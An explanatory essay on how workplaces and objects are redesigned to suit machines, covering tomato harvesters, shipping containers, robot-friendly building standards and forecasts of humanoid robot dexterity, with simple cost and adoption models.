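Suppose a hospital uses robots to carry supplies along a route with 12 doors. An arm that can open doors adds $20,000 to the price of each robot, while an automatic opener costs $3,000 per door, or $36,000 for the whole route. Buying the arm is cheaper if the hospital has one robot, but changing the doors is cheaper if it has two or more. If the arm opens each door 97% of the time, the robot would also need help on 31% of trips. The arm is still worth having if the robot must pick things up when it arrives. The hospital could send small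 items like blood samples through a pneumatic tube instead of using a robot.

Someone washing up at a sink turns each plate over, feels for dried food and scrubs harder where it sticks. A dishwasher, which is built only for this job, holds the plates still in a rack and sprays them with hot water and detergent for an hour or more. Heat, chemicals and time replace the scrubbing, so the machine needs no fingers and doesn't have to find the dirt.

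People changed their kitchens and crockery to suit the dishwasher. Kitchen makers leave a gap for it about 60 centimetres wide, near the water supply and the drain, and shops label plates as dishwasher-safe. Most households still wash wooden spoons and good knives by hand. The machine does the rest of the washing, but people still do much of the handling, including scraping the plates, loading them and putting them away.

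### A tomato for a machine to pick

In 1942, Jack Hanna, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, began breeding tomatoes for canning and sauces so that a machine could harvest them, according to the university's *Tomato industry saviors*. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) reports that picking 75 tons a day by hand took a crew of 30 efficient workers. The vines kept growing and setting fruit, so the crew often had to pick the same field several times. The pickers had to see which tomatoes were ripe, pull them off without bruising them, and leave the others to ripen.

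A machine that cut down the whole vine could harvest a field only once, so the fruit had to ripen together. Hanna selected plants that stopped growing at a certain size and set their fruit at about the same time. The tomatoes also had to come off the vine easily and survive rough handling. The agricultural engineer Coby Lorenzen joined Hanna in 1949 to design the harvester, which had to cut and lift the vines, then separate the tomatoes. The first commercial model appeared in 1960.

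With the harvester, people no longer had to pick each fruit by hand, but they still had to judge it. More than a dozen sorters rode on the first harvesters. Together they could bring in 75 tons in a 10-hour day, a job that had taken 30 pickers.

Few growers bought the machine at first, because the Bracero programme supplied American farms with cheap labour from Mexico. Machines harvested 3.5% of California's processing tomatoes in 1964, when the programme ended, 70% in 1966 and 92% in 1968. The plant and the machine had taken nearly 20 years to develop, but most of the industry switched within four years. The canneries had to change too, because the fruit now arrived in half-ton bins and needed more washing and sorting. Other farms also adapted. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) found that the programme's end had no clear effect on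 farm wages, partly because farmers adopted methods that needed less labour and changed which crops they grew.

California's processing-tomato harvest employed about 50,000 people in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, although the crop had grown by half. Electronic sorters later replaced most of the workers on the harvesting machines, which now carry two to four people. By 2010, the labour needed to harvest a ton had fallen by 92%, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) put the gross return to society at around ten times the cost of research and development. That would have been enough to compensate the pickers for their lost wages and still leave a large gain, but the pickers had no organisation to demand compensation and received none.

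Fresh tomatoes are the main exception. In 2015, UC Davis described workers still picking them by hand, "very gently". A tough skin does little harm in a tomato that a cannery will peel or crush, but people are more likely to mind it in a salad.

### One box for every cargo

Hanna changed the object that the machine had to handle, whereas shippers left their goods unchanged and packed them in containers that a crane could handle.

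A typical ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, according to *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017). Workers took each item off a truck or train, moved it into a warehouse, then out to the dock and onto a pallet. A winch lifted the pallet into the hold, where dockworkers unpacked it and stowed every piece. At the other end, workers did the same in reverse. Moving goods across the ocean often cost 15% or even 20% of their value.

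In April 1956, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean had a crane load 58 aluminium truck bodies onto an old tanker in Newark, New Jersey, and five days later trucks collected them in Houston. The ship and cranes had been built for other purposes. A purpose-built crane followed in January 1959. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) reports that it could load a 40,000-pound (18-tonne) box every three minutes, more than 40 times a dockworker gang's average rate. To get the full benefit, companies also had to change ships, ports, trucks, trains and storage.

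Companies took longer to agree on a standard shipping container than to build a crane to lift it. McLean's company started with 33-foot containers, a rival in California used 24-foot ones, and an Australian ship carried boxes 16 feet 8 inches long, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018). Cranes lifted some by hooks on top and others by fittings at the corners. Each company wanted the box that suited its own customers, and at least one railway saw incompatibility as a way to keep customers from using a competitor. The US Navy, which might have to supply troops with a fleet of mismatched ships, pressed for a common size. By 1966, negotiators had settled on lengths of 20 and 40 feet, and McLean had let everyone use his company's patented corner fittings for free. Countries took until 1983 to adopt containers for international trade, so the whole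 change took about 27 years.

Dockworkers' output rose from 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 to 30 tons in 1970–71, according to *The Geography of Transport Systems*. In the United States, dockworkers' jobs fell from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986, though Talley's *Port Dockworkers* lists port privatisation as well as containers among the causes of such losses. American dockworkers did better than the tomato pickers at getting compensation. They had unions, and after repeated strikes they won payments for those who lost their jobs.

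British dockworkers had legal protection against redundancy until 1989. LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017) describes a study that followed them for up to 40 years and found that they did no worse than similar unskilled men in other jobs, but those men also did badly. Employment in the old port districts was still lower than elsewhere four decades later.

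At one of the world's most automated terminals, in Rotterdam, people still work the twist locks on board the ships, according to Lloyd's List's *‘Robots don’t pay taxes’* (2025). A twist lock fastens a container's corner to whatever is above or below it. People also still do much of the packing and unpacking of containers. Containers moved the handling of single items away from the docks, often to warehouses like those where Amazon now uses robots to shelve goods.

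### Hospital doors and plastic bags

Moxi, a one-handed robot from Diligent Robotics in Texas, fetches supplies and lab results for hospital nurses. IEEE Spectrum's *Remaking the World for Robots* reports that in early trials Moxi could not open every kind of door or use the stairs, so the company sent a person along to help. Diligent thought that hospitals might change their door handles and organise supplies around ramps if the robot proved useful. Like the accessibility rules on handles, these changes would also help people who have trouble gripping or climbing.

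A hospital in St. Gallen, Switzerland, has linked its lifts to 30 driverless vehicles that carry laundry, food, medical equipment and waste. Quirke (2026), in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*, reports that the hospital added this requirement after construction had begun, and that it will have 50 vehicles by 2027. Software coordinates the vehicles with the lifts, so they don't need to press buttons.

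Parcels have changed along with robots too. Brooks describes a "co-evolution" between soft shipping packages and suction cups, which can now grab such packages more easily and quickly than any other kind of robot hand. The greatest weight a suction cup can hold from above is roughly

$$F = \Delta p\,A,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the difference between the air pressure outside and inside the cup and $A$ is the area it covers. A cup 4 centimetres across, with the pressure inside lowered by 50,000 pascals (about half an atmosphere), can hold up to 63 newtons, or a little over 6 kilograms. If air leaks in, the pressure difference shrinks and the load falls. A knitted jumper leaks a lot of air, but the same jumper in a plastic bag leaks very little. The bag therefore does for the suction cup what the container did for the crane, and the robot hardly needs to deal with the jumper at all. Retailers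 probably had other reasons to like these bags, such as lower postage, which would have helped them spread.

### Rules for robot-friendly buildings

Governments in Asia have started to organise changes like these. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry launched its policy of "robot-friendly environments" in 2019. One of its officials, Itabashi Yohei (2024), explains the reasoning in *ロボットの社会実装のキーコンセプト「ロボットフレンドリーな環境」の実現* ("Creating robot-friendly environments"). Japanese engineers are good at fitting a robot to one particular site, but this produces a one-off system that other customers can't use, so sales stay low and prices remain high. The ministry therefore wants customers to agree on common surroundings, so that the same cheap robot can work for all of them.

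In buildings, this has meant standardising how robots communicate with lifts and security doors. An industry association set up in 2022 now publishes the standards. The food programme is more relevant to dexterity. Shops specify how a packed lunch must look, and a production line designed for one shop's lunch may be useless for another's. The ministry is working with retailers to relax these demands, and with manufacturers to standardise parts of the tray. For shops, it is planning a shared database that would give a robot each product's centre of gravity and the best way to grip it. Itabashi wrote in March 2024 that robots in these newer fields were not yet widespread.

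The Singapore standard *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (Singapore Standards, 2025) sets out the minimum information that robots and buildings must exchange, including during a fire or a power cut. According to ACCESSCO (2026), a company that sells automatic doors in Singapore, a door on a robot's route must acknowledge the request, confirm that it is fully open, stay open until the robot has passed, and report any fault so that no more robots come that way. Installers may also have to adjust the door's sensors, because sensors set for people can miss a low robot. Singapore's first large-scale installation of software linking different robots and building systems began only in 2023, at a business park. *AMR Technical Study Part 1 (Guidelines for Infra)* (MOHH, AIC and HOPE Technik, 2023), a guide for nursing homes, covers chargers,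 space for robots to dock with trolleys, and how to calculate whether the investment will pay.

South Korea is at an earlier stage. In May 2025, its land ministry began a project to develop technology by 2028 for designing, building and running robot-friendly buildings. Standards and certification are to follow. The Asia Business Daily's *Comfortable Coexistence for Humans and Robots... Government Advances Building Technologies* lists two hospitals and a terminal as possible test sites. The project's budget is 20.3 billion won (about $15 million), according to Financial News' *Kyung Hee University Selected for 'Smart+ Building Core Technology Development Project'* (2025). The private testing company UL has verified Hyundai's headquarters in Seoul as a robot-friendly building. UL Solutions' *Robot Friendly Building* lists the criteria as wireless communication, network management, and infrastructure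 for robots to operate and find their way.

Most of these rules help robots move around a building. Being able to call the lift, for example, helps a robot reach the right floor but doesn't make it better at changing sheets. Apart from Japan's work on food, packaging and shops, the programmes do little to help robots handle objects.

### How fast do places change?

If owners replace a fraction $r$ of buildings each year, the share of today's buildings still standing after $t$ years is

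$$(1-r)^t.$$

If 1% of buildings are replaced each year, about 82% of today's buildings (0.99²⁰) will still be standing after 20 years. Even if every new building suited robots perfectly, today's buildings would still make up half of the stock after 69 years. These figures assume that old and new buildings are equally likely to be replaced and that the stock doesn't grow. If the number of buildings also grew by 1% a year, today's buildings would make up 67% of the stock after 20 years.

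Things inside buildings wear out sooner than the buildings themselves. The rates below for kitchens and appliances are illustrative and correspond to replacing a kitchen every 20 years on average and an appliance every 10.

| What owners replace | Share replaced each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1% | 90% | 82% |
| Kitchens | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| Appliances | 10% | 35% | 12% |

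A new dishwasher could have a door that opens on command and a rack that slides out by itself. The manufacturer would need to design this only once, and the design would reach most kitchens within 20 years without any remodelling. Packaging can change faster, because people throw it away within days. If supermarkets delivered food in a few sizes of box, all with the same handle, a robot could unload the shopping as easily in an old house as in a new one, though it would still have to open the packets inside.

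Owners can also adapt a building without replacing it. ACCESSCO says that most of its robot-related work is on existing buildings. Where an opening cannot be widened, it can fit doors whose panels slide behind one another to leave a larger gap. In December 2026, Mitsubishi Electric Building Solutions announced a service that connects robots from several manufacturers to lifts and access controls. The company tests the combinations in advance to reduce the design work for each building. It plans to start offering the service in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan in April 2027. If owners replaced 1% of buildings a year and adapted another 4%, 36% would remain unchanged after 20 years.

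### What holds owners back

Cost is the most obvious obstacle, especially for small buildings. A $20,000 lift connection costs $200 per home in a block of 100 flats but $5,000 per home in a block of four. A family in a house must pay the full cost of any changes.

Adapting buildings is also slow because they have so many owners. Shipping lines and railways took years to agree on a standard container, and there were far fewer of them than there are homeowners. A tenant who owns a robot may have no right to alter the front door, and the landlord who pays for the door gets no use from the robot. Owners may also wait until robots are common before adapting their buildings, while robot makers can't count on adapted buildings until owners act. A large customer can break this deadlock, as the US Navy helped to do for containers, and a hospital group that buys hundreds of robots might do so for doors.

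Conservation rules may forbid owners of historic buildings to widen a doorway or put a ramp over stone steps. Many people also wouldn't want to make such changes, because they like rugs, stairs, crowded shelves and chairs that don't match. Some will adapt a little, and Itabashi mentions that shops already sell furniture designed to let robot vacuum cleaners underneath. But raising a sofa by a few centimetres is much easier for a family than keeping toys off the floor and every cup in its assigned place.

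### Changing only the places that pay

Robots can take over a large amount of work before these obstacles disappear everywhere. Suppose that hospitals, hotels, warehouses and big offices make up 5% of a country's buildings but contain 40% of its paid carrying and cleaning. Their owners could adapt these buildings for robots while the other 95% stayed the same. Like factory owners, they can also spread the cost over heavy use.

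Work can also move to places that suit machines. Ships on the route between Europe and Australia loaded at 11 ports before containers, and at three by 1970–71. The Port of London was badly suited to containers, but that didn't protect its dockworkers' jobs, because the trade went to places like Felixstowe, which had room for large ships and good road and rail links. California's share of America's processing tomatoes similarly rose from about half in the early 1960s to over 90% by 1980, while fields in Ohio and New Jersey declined.

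Some household chores could be done outside the home in the same way. A family with steep stairs and a narrow kitchen could send its towels to a laundry where robots like Gobano's fold them, and somebody would only have to carry the bag to the door. But making a bed or clearing dirty plates from the kitchen table has to happen in the house, so the family would still need a person or a robot that can cope with the house.

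## How long could people keep the advantage?

Few families will rebuild a narrow kitchen for a robot, so how long they need a person to clear the table depends mostly on how fast robots improve. Forecasts range from the end of 2026 to several decades from now. Forecasters disagree to some extent about robots, but much of the spread comes from defining success differently.

### What the forecasters said

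In March 2025, journalists asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, what would show that AI had become ubiquitous. He said one sign might be humanoid robots "wandering around", which he called a "few-years-away problem". Nellis reports in *Nvidia CEO* that Huang expected factories to use humanoids widely in less than five years. He thought factories would come first because their tasks are specific and their surroundings controlled. This forecast hardly depends on dexterity, since a humanoid that only carried boxes would count. Huang also had a commercial interest, because he had just announced Nvidia software for such robots.

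In January 2026 he went much further, claiming that humanoids would match human ability within the year. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article from MIT Technology Review, reports this alongside Elon Musk's prediction that Tesla could be selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, is one of the sceptics in the article and estimates that robots will need another ten years before they do useful work in homes.

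Rodney Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away, as quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. In January 2026, he added that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it might improve markedly. He bases his caution partly on how slowly technology spreads. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and that hardware takes longer.

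| Forecast | What would have to happen | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2025 | Factories use humanoids widely | Before March 2030 | Mostly pilots and simple tasks |
| Huang, January 2026 | Humanoids match human ability | End of 2026 | Nowhere near |
| Musk | Tesla sells Optimus to the public | End of 2027 | Not yet on sale |
| Brooks, September 2025 | Humanoids with minimal dexterity make a profit | After September 2035 | No clear case so far |
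| Hurst, October 2026 | Robots do useful work in homes | About 2036 | People still control or guide much of it |

The deadline for Huang's January claim is less than four weeks away. In September, Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its trials at three fairly simple chores. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of Holson's challenges.

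His earlier forecast could still come true. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, while factories installed over 600,000 ordinary industrial robots. If humanoid shipments doubled every year, they would reach 240,000 in 2029. Many people would call that wide use if most of the robots went to factories. Many now go elsewhere. Scientific American noted in 2025 that customers mostly used Unitree's humanoids for research or demonstrations.

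Brooks's September forecast can't be confirmed until 2035, but it could be proved wrong at any time if somebody makes a profit from humanoid robots. The closest cases so far are probably Digit, which moves bins in warehouses, and Ultra's packing robots, which earn revenue but may not earn a profit or count as humanoids. Most of Brooks's dated predictions from 2018 also take the form "no earlier than". He has already declared himself right that no robot would be giving elderly people physical help with several tasks before 2028. He is probably right, but anyone who predicts late dates for everything will often be right when a field moves slowly.

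Some of his evidence quickly went out of date. His January list of what humanoids couldn't do included recharging themselves, although UBTECH's Walker S2 could already swap its own battery. In the summer of 2026 he complained that the "homes" in robot videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's trials in 30 rented homes partly address this complaint.

Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels, and often two-fingered grippers or suction cups, but still be called "humanoids". If factories have 200,000 of those by 2030, both men could claim to have been right, Huang about the number of robots and Brooks about their hands. Understanding AI's estimate of "many years — maybe even decades" is for the much harder goal of overcoming every major obstacle, including jobs that last for hours and safety around people. Robots could take over a great deal of paid work before then.

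It isn't even clear whether humanoids will reach factories or homes first. Huang expected factories, but The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests it may be homes.

### Reasons to expect a short lead

Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026, Generalist AI announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI then reported doing the same from a single video, for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. This is a big change in what companies are attempting, but the tasks differ, so the results don't show that teaching a robot has become 176 times easier.

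In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, the interviewer asked Goldberg, a prominent sceptic, to imagine that robots had displaced many workers within 10 or 20 years, and to explain what had gone differently from his expectations. He suggested that robots might have learned to repeat anything they saw on YouTube, or to watch somebody chop vegetables and then do it reliably. Learning from one demonstration meets part of what he described, but doing the task reliably afterwards is harder.

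It can be hard to tell whether a task is new to a robot. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.7 had nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without training for it, then found small amounts of relevant data that might explain the result. A buyer may not care about the difference if the robot can learn new tasks quickly. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot that picks boxes from shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse and needs five minutes of training for each new product. A warehouse that added 100 products a week would need a little over eight hours of training a week, which seems manageable. The robot's speed was a bigger problem, at around 40 seconds per item, though Galbot says newer ones are twice as fast.

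Copying skills between robots could matter even more than learning them quickly. Suppose an unusual object, such as a jar with a left-handed thread, turns up once in every 10,000 hours of work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would meet it about once every five years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would meet it about eight times a day, and once engineers had taught one robot to handle it, they could update all the others. This only works if the robots record what went wrong and somebody finds the right response. People can also teach each other, but they can't copy a colleague's feel for a jar lid directly and need time to develop it themselves.

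Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology make it into a deployed robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. Vision-language-action models may be an exception. Google introduced one, RT-2, in July 2023, and by 2026 Ultra's robots were packing customers' orders with Physical Intelligence's models. That took only about three years, although Ultra's robots have remote human helpers and Brooks was talking about robots that work by themselves. Falling prices for robot hands should also make it cheaper to try robots in more places.

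AI could shorten this further by doing some of the robotics research, such as writing control software or working out why a grasp failed, but it can't speed up every step equally. Suppose a new robot hand takes a year to design and program and another year to build and wear-test. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to about 13. To cut it much further, engineers would have to shorten the testing too, perhaps by predicting wear in simulation.

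### Reasons to expect a long one

Rare failures take a long time to measure. If a robot causes injuries at a rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours of testing is about $e^{-rn}$. For a company to be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, it needs roughly

$$n = \frac{3}{r}$$

hours without an injury. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, it would need 300,000 hours. That would take 100 robots 150 days at 20 hours a day. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in 15 days, but the company may not be allowed to put 1,000 robots in homes until it has the evidence. It may also have to repeat some of the testing whenever it changes the software.

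Some robot faults appear only with age. Understanding AI describes how a few of Agility's humanoids began to collapse whenever they crouched, then worked normally if they stood up again. Flexing over thousands of steps had moved a circuit board in the leg enough for crouching to disconnect a cable, so a faster computer would not have found the fault sooner.

Heat is a more immediate problem for Unitree's G1, a cheap and popular humanoid. As of July 2026, it could work for 5 to 15 minutes before cooling down for 10, so it could work between a third and 60% of the time. This may be because its parts are cheap. One of the Sawyer robots made by Brooks's former company ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before it was retired in late 2025. That is about 17 years of full-time work for a person, but Sawyer had no legs to overheat and did not depend on delicate fingers.

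Making a robot safer can also make it less useful. 1X designed Neo to be light and to yield when it hits something, but still excludes families with young children from its planned home tests. Brooks points out that light robots can't carry much, let alone support an elderly person getting out of bed. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch coffee, collect laundry and make beds, and they argue that this will remain fiction without work on safety. A light robot could do most of those jobs, but staff would still have to do the lifting and any task that required a sense of touch that robots didn't yet have.

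Then companies have to manufacture the robots. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. If each lasted ten years, makers would have to build around 100 million a year to maintain that number. To reach that rate from 15,000 in 2025, annual production would have to grow by about 42% a year for 25 years. Total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. Humanoid production would have to grow faster than that for about three times as long.

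Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* compares the Morgan Stanley forecast with the spread of robot vacuum cleaners, which only 15% of American households own 24 years after the first successful models. But air fryers, its other example, came out eight years after robot vacuums, and two-thirds of American households have one. Households can evidently adopt a machine quickly if it is cheap and does the job well, so the slow spread of robot vacuums may be due more to the vacuums' shortcomings than to households' reluctance. Most of California's tomato growers also switched to harvesters within four years.

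### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have tested whether a place designed for people gives them a lasting advantage over machines. Road signs are made for human eyes, and drivers often settle who goes first with a nod or a wave. Nobody rebuilt San Francisco to suit driverless cars, but Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, now operates in 11 cities, and Understanding AI reports that its cars crash less than human drivers in the same areas.

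Driverless cars took a long time to develop. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and rode in one of Google's in 2012. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. The next year, Ford promised to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021, and the president of Lyft predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. All of them were wrong by years. By summer 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars, and in May it had pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents.

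The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think robot manipulation now feels like driverless cars did in 2015. If robots also took 11 years to get from that stage to a service covering a few cities without a person controlling each robot, the service would arrive in about 2037, close to Hurst's estimate. The comparison is weak evidence for a date because it relies on one technology's history. It is more useful for showing what might be harder or easier for robots.

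Roads are easier for machines than homes, partly because lanes and signs follow common rules and a map of a street usually stays accurate for months. A car also needs to control only its steering and speed, whereas a hand alone may have 20 degrees of freedom. The most important difference is that a car avoids touching things. It can keep a metre away from a parked van without knowing how heavy or slippery the van is, but a robot has to touch a glass to wash it, so the glass's weight and slipperiness matter. Ordinary driving also produces useful training examples, which Tesla collects from its customers' cars, while people washing up don't record how hard they squeeze.

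Homes are easier than roads in one important respect, because most mistakes there do little harm. Goldberg says that a parcel business can tolerate dropping about 1% of its packages, while a small error in a car can kill somebody. A home robot with a stable base can usually stop and wait with a towel in its gripper, but a car that stops in an intersection blocks traffic. A robot maker can also start with the easy chores and leave the glassware to people. These differences could bring useful home robots sooner than the history of self-driving cars would suggest, even though handling objects is harder than driving.

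Waymo also shows that a machine can take over the driving while people still do the driver's manual jobs. Gig workers hired through an app called Honk shut doors that passengers leave open and do other small fixes, for around $20 each. Other people clean the cars and plug them in to charge. More staff monitor the cars remotely and give instructions when the software can't handle a situation.

That arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

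Home robots with remote helpers could have the same trouble. If 1,000 robots each need one minute of help an hour, 17 helpers can just about keep up. If a change as small as a new cap on a supermarket's milk makes them all need a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 helpers. Robots that run the same software can share what they learn, but they can also all get stuck at once.

### A worse worker at a lower price

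A person can be better than a robot at every part of a job and still lose most of the work. Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour, works at half a person's speed, and needs help from a $30-an-hour worker 10% of the time. To do what a person does in an hour, the robot runs for two hours, which costs $10, and needs 12 minutes of the worker's time, which costs $6. The total is $16, compared with $30 for a person working alone.

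In general, the cost of one human-hour of output is

$$C = \frac{c + aw}{v},$$

where $c$ is the robot's hourly cost, $a$ is the share of its time for which it needs help, $w$ is the helper's hourly wage, and $v$ is the robot's speed relative to a person's. With $c = 5$ and $w = 30$, this gives:

| Robot's speed | Help 5% of the time | Help 10% of the time | Help 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
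| Same as a person | $6.50 | $8 | $12.50 |
| Half | $13 | $16 | $25 |
| A quarter | $26 | $32 | $50 |
| A tenth | $65 | $80 | $125 |

Physical Intelligence's robot works at between a tenth and a quarter of a person's speed, so at these prices it would be too expensive for most employers unless it needed very little help. A modest improvement would change that. If the robot needed help 10% of the time, going from a quarter of a person's speed to half would cut the cost from $32 to $16, even though the robot would still be far less dexterous than a person.

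The $5 figure is optimistic but possible. A $20,000 robot that lasted 8,000 working hours would cost $2.50 an hour to buy, and Understanding AI reports that the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting a robot to work. Huang said the going rate for renting a humanoid was probably $100,000. If he meant per year, a robot working 20 hours a day would cost about $13.70 an hour. At half speed and with the same help, its output would cost over $33 per human-hour, slightly more than the person's. The formula also leaves out breakages, insurance and customers who would rather have a person in the house. In the $16 example, those would have to add $14 per human-hour to cancel the saving.

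A worker could respond by accepting lower pay, but that makes the robot's helper cheaper too. If both earn the same wage, the person is cheaper only when

$$w < \frac{c}{v-a},$$

which here means less than $12.50 an hour. At $30, the employer uses only 12 minutes of human work for each human-hour of output, so customers would have to buy five times as much cleaning or packing to keep total human hours the same. What is left for the helper is mostly what the robot can't manage, such as stuck lids and tangled sleeves. Human dexterity survives in this example, but 80% of the hours per job don't.

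### Factories that robots build for robots

Robots may not need to master human places if they can produce most things elsewhere. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast page from the research organisation Forethought, outlines this possibility, which it calls an industrial explosion. The researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories become able to make more of themselves, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. The two also discuss an argument that the economy could double every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

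The second phase matters most for dexterity. A company could build a plant on empty land with a fixture at every station and a standard grip on every part, as car makers already do for welding. Robots too clumsy for a kitchen could work there. If the plant made robots and equipment for further plants, production could grow even if robots still couldn't hang up a shirt. People would keep their advantage in old houses and workshops, but those places would account for a shrinking share of economic output.

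The objection is that such a plant still depends on the rest of the world. Somebody has to clear the land, connect the electricity, and get ore, chips and bearings from mines and factories where people now do the awkward jobs. One reader commented on the Forethought page that tooling and supply chains are the usual bottleneck in manufacturing. In the discussion of Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion*, a commenter suggests growing robots from living tissue, partly because ordinary robots depend on complex global supply chains. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that progress in robotics is still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, where one success may have taken 100 attempts. A factory that reproduces itself needs robots that succeed far more often.

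Even a small amount of remaining human work could greatly slow the growth in the number of robots. Suppose there are a million robots and their number could double every year, but each new one still takes 200 hours of human work to produce. A million people working 2,000 hours a year could then support 10 million new robots a year. The total would double for four years, to 16 million, and then rise by only 10 million a year, reaching 76 million after ten years. Without the limit on human work, it would pass a billion. If better design cut the human work to 20 hours per robot, the total after ten years would be 428 million. More people could also join in, especially if AI told them what to do, as in the first phase that Davidson and MacAskill describe. Manual workers would then be in great demand for a while, because there would be too few of them to do all the work the AI had planned.

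Repair is the hardest part to remove. Today's automated lines still rely on people to clear jams, but a plant built only for robots might have no walkways, lighting or breathable air, so people couldn't get in to do that. Its designers could build every machine from modules that a simple robot can unplug and replace, and send the broken ones to a workshop. Most repairs would then become the kind of repetitive handling that robots already do well. But a person or robot would still have to open each broken module and find the fault, which would vary from one module to the next.
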